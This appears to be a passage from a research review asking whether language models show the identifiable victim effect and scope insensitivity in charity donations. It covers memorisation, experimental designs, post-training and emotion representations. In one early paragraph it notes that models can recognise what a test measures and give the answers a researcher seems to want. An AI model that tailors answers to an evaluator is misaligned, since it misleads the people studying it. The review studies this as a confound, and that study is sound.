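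The models did much better at recognising what each item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues call this memorisation too, but the models may only be inferring the answer from the item's wording. Someone who had never seen a personality test could guess that a question about being talkative measures extraversion. The strongest models could also choose answers that produced a requested score, missing it by only about 0.1 points on average. A model can therefore give the answers a researcher seems to want even if the questionnaire was not in its training data, and it can do the same with a charity appeal. Removing famous texts from the training data would not prevent a model from guessing the purpose of a test.

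The evidence on published experiments is more reassuring. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models the materials from published studies of human reasoning and asked for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 correctly, or about 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. Models did not agree significantly more with the human results when their guesses were closer to the right title, though the correlation for Gemini was slightly positive, at 0.11. Naming the exact title is a hard test of memory, however, because a model could easily know that people give more to a named child without knowing that the paper is called *Sympathy and callousness*.

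Exact results seem even harder to remember. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified 14 of 180 papers as ones it recalled, but none of the effect sizes it then gave was within 0.20 of the correct value.

### Evidence against simple recall

In Raiyan's Experiment 1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1 gave more on average in response to statistics than to a named child, which a model that merely repeated the published result would never do. Both reversals depended on temperature, so they are not very reliable, but the models' responses to the lesson about the effect and to groups of identified children also differed from those in the original human studies.

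The models can't have been copying these studies in detail, but they could still have learned the main finding, that people give more to an identified victim, and generated the rest. A reversal also doesn't show that a model failed to recognise the test, because a model that recognises a famous bias might overcorrect for it and favour the statistical victims.

Models also show effects that the original studies did not find. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. Its effects were often larger than people's, and some were significant where the human study had found no significant effect. These additional effects can't come from memorised results, because nobody had reported them, though the model may have inferred what the researchers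 hoped to find.

The strongest evidence that recognition isn't necessary comes from Liu and colleagues, who examined two of their 12 studies more closely. One was Joshua Knobe's experiment, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. The other was the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return.

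They asked two models afterwards whether they could name the source.

| Model | Knobe: named the source | Knobe: agreement with people | Trust game: named the source | Trust game: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

GPT-OSS-120B reproduced Knobe's result almost perfectly, though it could rarely identify the experiment. Both models usually recognised the trust game but reproduced its results poorly. Averaged over four models, rewording the materials or removing names lowered agreement scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

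This is good evidence against the idea that a model behaves like people only because it recognises a particular text. It does not rule out subtler effects of memory, because training on a text could influence a model's answer even if the model can't name the source, and the reworded versions kept the same structure, quantities and answer options. In the trust game, the agreement with human results was low to begin with, so rewording could not have reduced it much. With only two studies and a few models, the result may not extend to Rokia, whose name, age and country appear together in many accounts of the same experiment.

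### Testing the identifiable victim effect in four versions

Bose's design would work well for donations. One pair of appeals would use the familiar texts about Rokia and the food crisis. The other pair would describe an invented disaster. For example, the named appeal could read:

> Floods on the island of Tarvane have spoiled the wells. Ilse Moravan, 52, repairs ferry engines and has had no clean water at home since March. Each $8 pays for one person's clean water for a month.

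The statistical appeal would replace Ilse with numbers:

> Floods on the island of Tarvane have spoiled the wells, and 6,400 people have had no clean water at home since March. Each $8 pays for one person's clean water for a month.

The Rokia texts would need a similar change, because in Raiyan's version only the appeal for the named child promises a definite benefit. Researchers could remove that promise and end both appeals with "Each $8 feeds one child for a month."

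All the prompts would ask the same question: "A relief fund has $40 left. How much should it give to this appeal: $0, $8, $16, $24, $32 or $40?" This wording leaves out the $5 survey payment, which is a clue to the original experiment, and doesn't ask the model to imitate a person. Half of the prompts would begin with "This is a replication of the identifiable victim effect experiment", and the other half would begin with the appeal.

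Each prompt would contain only one appeal. In the unnamed version, a model that read about Ilse would see no statistical appeal, so it could not easily tell that the prompt was part of an experiment. The measure would be the model's donation to the named victim minus its donation in response to the statistics, as a percentage of the budget. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | Likeliest explanation |
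|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | A general tendency to favour identified victims |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | A response tied to the familiar text |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Acting out the effect when the prompt names it |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Acting out the effect after recognising either the text or the name |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | A general tendency that the model corrects when it knows what the test is about |

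Real results would probably be less clear-cut. For instance, if the preference for the named victim were 20 percent of the budget with the textbook appeals and 12 percent with the invented ones, both memory and a general tendency might contribute. The difference could also come from the content, since Rokia is a starving child and Ilse is an adult without clean water. Researchers should write many invented appeals, some of them about hungry children, and take the textbook appeals from several published experiments, including Kogut and Ritov's sick children. Testing many wordings of each appeal once or twice would be more informative than running a single pair a hundred times.

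To measure the effect of playing a participant, researchers would repeat these prompts with Raiyan's role instruction. If the preference for Ilse were zero without the role and 20 percent of the budget with it, the model would be imitating a donor, and the result would be weak evidence of how it would allocate a foundation's money. In a separate conversation, researchers could also ask the model where each appeal comes from, so that the question could not influence the donation.

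Describing the experiment falsely would show whether a model simply produces the result the prompt leads it to expect. Bose proposes giving experiments the wrong name but has not yet tried it. The prompt could claim to replicate a made-up "crowd appeal effect", in which people give more when an appeal describes thousands of victims. If a model that had favoured Ilse now gave more to the statistical appeal, it would be following the description. If it still favoured her by the same amount, the description and any memory of Rokia would both be unlikely explanations.

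## Where the effects could come from

A model might favour a named child because its training text is more emotional about individuals, because later training rewards warm answers, or because something like distress influences its choice. Its weak response to large numbers could also come simply from the way it turns any quantity into an answer. Researchers have not tested these four explanations against one another, and more than one could be true. For instance, a model could learn an emotional pattern from news stories, and human raters could then strengthen it.

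The best evidence about where the effects come from is for scope insensitivity, which already appears in one base model. The evidence that later training enlarges the identifiable victim effect is much weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

### The language of large death tolls

If people write about mass deaths in flatter language than about a few deaths, a model that learns to predict their text should learn the pattern too. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues looked for this pattern in New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, online news from 2010 to 2016, and comments on two Reddit forums about politics and world news. Their program found more than 118,000 texts containing a number followed by a phrase such as "people died". For each text, it then averaged people's ratings of how positive and how intense the words are, both from 1 to 9.

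The table shows how much these averages would change, according to the fitted trends, as the death toll rises from one to a million. The trends control for the type of event, such as a war or a flood.

| Source | Texts mentioning deaths | Change in positivity | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 16,152 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Online news | 80,912 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Reddit | 21,214 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.06 |

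The pattern mostly fits psychic numbing. In both news collections, texts that mentioned 10 to 99 deaths were the most negative, and those that mentioned 1,000 or more were the least negative of the texts that mentioned any deaths. Sadness became slightly more common with higher death tolls in the New York Times but less common in the other two collections.

But the changes are tiny. In the New York Times, mentioning terrorism makes a text about 0.08 points more negative, nearly twice the difference between a text about one death and a text about a million. Averaging over a whole article could hide some of the effect, since many of its words have nothing to do with the deaths, but counting only the words within 750 characters of the death phrase hardly changed the results.

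A model trained to predict the next word would probably learn a pattern like this. It should give slightly more probability to calm words after a sentence about three million deaths than after one about thirty. But a difference of a few hundredths of a point in tone seems too small to explain the result of Raiyan's Experiment 7, where the average gift fell by 91 cents when the number of children rose from one to three million. Training text also includes plenty of explicit statements that more deaths are worse.

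The study provides even less evidence about named victims. An article reporting that Joe Smith died usually doesn't say that "one person died", so the program would miss it. Bhatia and colleagues recognised that texts about single deaths might be unusual and found much the same trends without them, but this makes it clearer that the result is about numbers rather than named victims.

*Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) analysed more than 14,000 articles from the first year of the war in Gaza. The Western outlets it covered were more likely to present Israeli victims as identifiable individuals, and presented Palestinian victims mainly as undifferentiated groups. A model trained on such articles could learn to associate individual detail with sympathy, but also with particular nationalities, so its training text would not isolate the effect of identification any better than the Rokia prompts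 do.

Charity appeals may be a more direct source than news, because they put a named child next to a request for money. Raiyan points out that humanitarian stories and persuasive appeals are common in training data. A model could learn from them that a child's story goes with generous giving, without learning anything about how emotional the language is. It could also have learned the published result of the Rokia experiment. Nobody has measured how often these texts occur in a model's training data, or how much they affect its donations.

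### What later training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, could teach a model to show the most care for whoever a prompt describes most vividly, because raters may prefer answers that sound caring. Raiyan's main evidence is that LLaMA 3 70B had an effect of d = 0.47 as a base model and 1.38 as an instruction-tuned model.

In dollars, the two versions hardly differ. At temperature 0.7, where results for both are available, they gave these average amounts:

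| LLaMA 3 70B | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.00 | $2.25 | 75 cents | 0.41 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.20 | 80 cents | 1.14 |

The value of d nearly triples because the tuned model's answers vary much less, with a pooled standard deviation of about $0.70 instead of $1.85. The clearest difference is that the tuned model gave about $2 more in response to each appeal.

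Post-training may still have changed the preference for a named child. The tuned model gave the maximum to every named child, so its gap might have been much larger with a budget of $100. The base model's gap is also very uncertain. If that model gave one fixed answer to each version of the appeals, as its averages suggest, its 75-cent gap comes from comparing four gifts with four others, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.6).

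The smaller pair, LLaMA 3 8B, gives no useful evidence because of the $5 ceiling and the base version's unreadable answers. Raiyan nevertheless lists this pair, along with the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, as support for the idea that training on human ratings amplifies the effect. But the GPT-OSS contrast compares two sizes of model rather than one model before and after post-training, and the larger model's preference reversed when the temperature changed.

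Raiyan acknowledges that a base model and its tuned version can differ in ways other than training on human ratings, so even a clear difference in their results would not show that the ratings caused it.

Post-training can create biases, such as the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found only in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. But the donation experiment doesn't show that post-training consistently pushes models towards named victims, since the effects for the fourteen tuned models ranged from −0.85 to 1.56. Different companies' training may push models in different directions, or the test may be too noisy to reveal a common direction.

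Some evidence suggests that scope insensitivity doesn't require post-training. Marks and Vollberg asked the base model Llama 3.1 405B how winning or losing small sums would feel, with one outcome per prompt. Its ratings grew with the sum raised to a power of about 0.07, so it rated a tenfold larger win only about 1.2 times as strongly. The scale's maximum of 50 doesn't fully explain this, because the fitted curve stays below it, rising only from about 37 for winning £1 to about 44 for winning £12. The tuned models' exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so the base model was among the less sensitive models.

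Marks and Vollberg call their base-model evidence preliminary. The provider withdrew the model before their main experiment, so the ratings come from an earlier version of the prompts, which had missing spaces between sentences and didn't state the 50 percent chance of winning. The prompts were about money rather than lives, and they labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, which may have led the base model to imitate a chatbot. The result shows that a model can be insensitive to amounts without post-training, but there was no tuned version of the same model to compare it with, so it's unclear whether post-training increases or reduces the insensitivity.

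### Did distress cause the donations?

Raiyan tested the emotional explanation in Experiment 8, where the appeals described one child or eight in varying detail. After naming a donation, each model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it felt each of ten emotions. The ratings for worried, upset, sad, disturbed and troubled made up a distress score, and those for sympathetic, compassionate, tender, moved and softhearted made up an empathy score.

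Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect could pass through an intermediate variable, such as distress. It multiplies the increase in the distress score due to identification by the extra amount a model gives for each point of distress when identification stays the same. If a fuller description raised distress by half a point, and each point was associated with giving 20 cents more, the path through distress would account for 10 cents.

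| Path from identification to donation | Estimated effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Through distress | 0.111 | 27% |
| Through empathy | 0.024 | 6% |
| Neither | 0.28 | about 67% |

The total effect is 0.41, presumably in dollars. A full description raised gifts by about 37 cents on average, so the analysis may use a slightly different comparison. Even taken at face value, the analysis shows that the two sets of ratings together account for only a third of the increase.

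The distress path was stronger for a single child than for a group, which Raiyan takes as confirmation of the mechanism that Kogut and Ritov proposed for people. But identification increased the models' donations more for the group, so distress seems to explain less where the effect was larger.

The main problem is that the donation comes before the ratings in the same reply, as in Experiment 1, so a model may produce ratings to match the amount already in its reply.

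The analysis can't detect this. Suppose the description affects only the donation, and a model then rates its distress one point higher for every extra dollar it has given. Descriptions that identify a child would lead to larger donations and therefore higher distress ratings, and distress would predict donations. The analysis would report that the description affected donations through distress, although distress had no influence on them.

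Some models may also tend to choose high values on any scale, which would raise both the donation and the distress ratings. Asking for the ratings first would fix the order of the questions but not this problem. It might also lead a model that has just described itself as very upset to give more to be consistent.

The statistical support is also uncertain. If the models repeated their answers, as they seem to have done in Experiment 1, even the path through distress would not be statistically significant after the same rough correction (p ≈ 0.10).

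### Emotion representations inside a model

Researchers can measure a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it reports. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that distinguishes one emotion, such as desperation, from the others.

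To test whether these patterns affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style Elo scores. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose the altered one about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 percent of the time with "hostile" added.

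This is much better evidence of a cause than the distress ratings, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and its choices changed too. It shows that emotion representations can influence this model's preferences, but not how much they do so without intervention.

The representations also responded to what a number meant. In one prompt, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger with the higher dose, but only in the model's later layers, after it had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. A model's emotion-like response can therefore depend on quantity, but it is unknown whether the response is stronger for three million hungry children than for one.

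As Raiyan notes, this research did not test the identifiable victim effect. It also studied only one model. Claude Opus 4.6, a related model from the same company, gave $3 to almost everybody in the donation experiment. If Opus has similar representations, they aren't enough to produce the effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models develop emotion representations in pretraining, because predicting what a person will write requires some idea of how that person feels. They think post-training then shapes how the assistant uses these representations. On this account, emotion-like processing is one way that training text and human ratings could affect a donation, so it is compatible with the first two explanations. They also stress that the representations don't imply that the model feels anything.

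### Numbers and answer scales

Some insensitivity to the number of victims may come from how models handle numbers in general. Models may respond mainly to the ratio between two numbers, as Mazeika and colleagues assumed when they fitted log curves to forced choices. When models rated one amount of money at a time, their ratings also barely changed with the amount, although no suffering was involved.

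Marks and Vollberg describe the separate ratings as close to a step, in which any win is very good and any loss is bad. For GPT-4o mini, the exponent was at most 0.03, so a tenfold larger sum changed its rating by no more than 7 percent. The standard estimate for people is about 0.88, which means a tenfold larger sum counts about 7.6 times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate for people comes from choices instead of ratings, but the gap is so wide that the model's ratings probably reflect how it fills in a scale as well as anything it has learned about human feelings.

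Training text could also affect how models handle numbers without any change in tone. According to an account published by the British Academy, people respond weakly to large disasters because they judge each death toll against the ones they usually encounter. Where mass deaths are rare, a medium-sized disaster is shocking, but larger ones soon seem alike.

In Bhatia and colleagues' counts from the New York Times, a toll of 10 is higher than the toll in 48 percent of the texts that mention deaths, a toll of 100 is higher than in 80 percent, and a toll of 1,000 is higher than in 96 percent. A reader who judged a toll by its rank among these would therefore see a large difference between 10 and 100 deaths but little between 1,000 and a million. On Reddit, 39 percent of such texts mention 1,000 deaths or more, though many of these are exaggerated references to a million. A model that learned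 mainly from Reddit should therefore distinguish large tolls better, but nobody has tested this.

The way models handle numbers can't explain all of the effects. Treating numbers as ratios or ranks wouldn't make a model give *less* as the number of victims rises, as happened in Experiment 7. It also can't explain why a full description increased gifts to a single child, since the number of children was the same with and without the description. A limited answer scale can make a decline more likely, but it can't cause one on its own.

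### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would test one model at different stages of its training. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at these stages. Researchers could give the same appeals to the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the version trained on human ratings. They could calculate the average gift from the probability the model assigns to each possible amount, so they wouldn't need a readable reply. This would solve the problem with LLaMA 3 8B and remove the effect of temperature. The budget should be $100, and the main result should be a gap in dollars.

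If the gap were already $10 in the base model and stayed at $10 through later training, that training would not be needed to explain it. If the gap first appeared after training on human ratings, that stage would be the most likely cause. Developers could test this by repeating that stage without the charity and hardship examples.

To test whether training text contributes to these effects, researchers would have to change the text. They could further train two copies of a small base model on disaster reports, giving one copy the original reports and the other a version rewritten to be equally emotional at every death toll. If the second copy then responded more strongly to the number of victims, that would suggest that the tone of news can cause numbing. The experiment would not prove that tone causes numbing in existing models, which learned from far more varied text.

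Researchers could use emotion vectors to test the third explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors' activity just before a reply begins predicts the reply's emotional tone. Researchers could measure distress at that point, before the model has given an amount, and then suppress it. The most important result would be which gifts change, as this hypothetical example shows.

| | Named child | Statistics | Gap |
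|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Suppressed: distress causes the preference | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Suppressed: distress causes only general generosity | $30 | $20 | $10 |

Suppressing a random pattern of the same strength should leave the gap alone. If it doesn't, the intervention may simply be disrupting the model.

Researchers could test whether scope insensitivity comes from how a model handles numbers by asking about objects as well as victims. They could ask what a city should pay to repair 10, 1,000 or 100,000 equally busy park benches, and what a health service should pay to save the same numbers of children, with no upper limit on the answer. If the amounts levelled off equally for benches and children, the model would have a general difficulty with quantities. If they levelled off only for children, researchers should look for a cause in how the model treats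 victims, and could repeat the test with distress suppressed.
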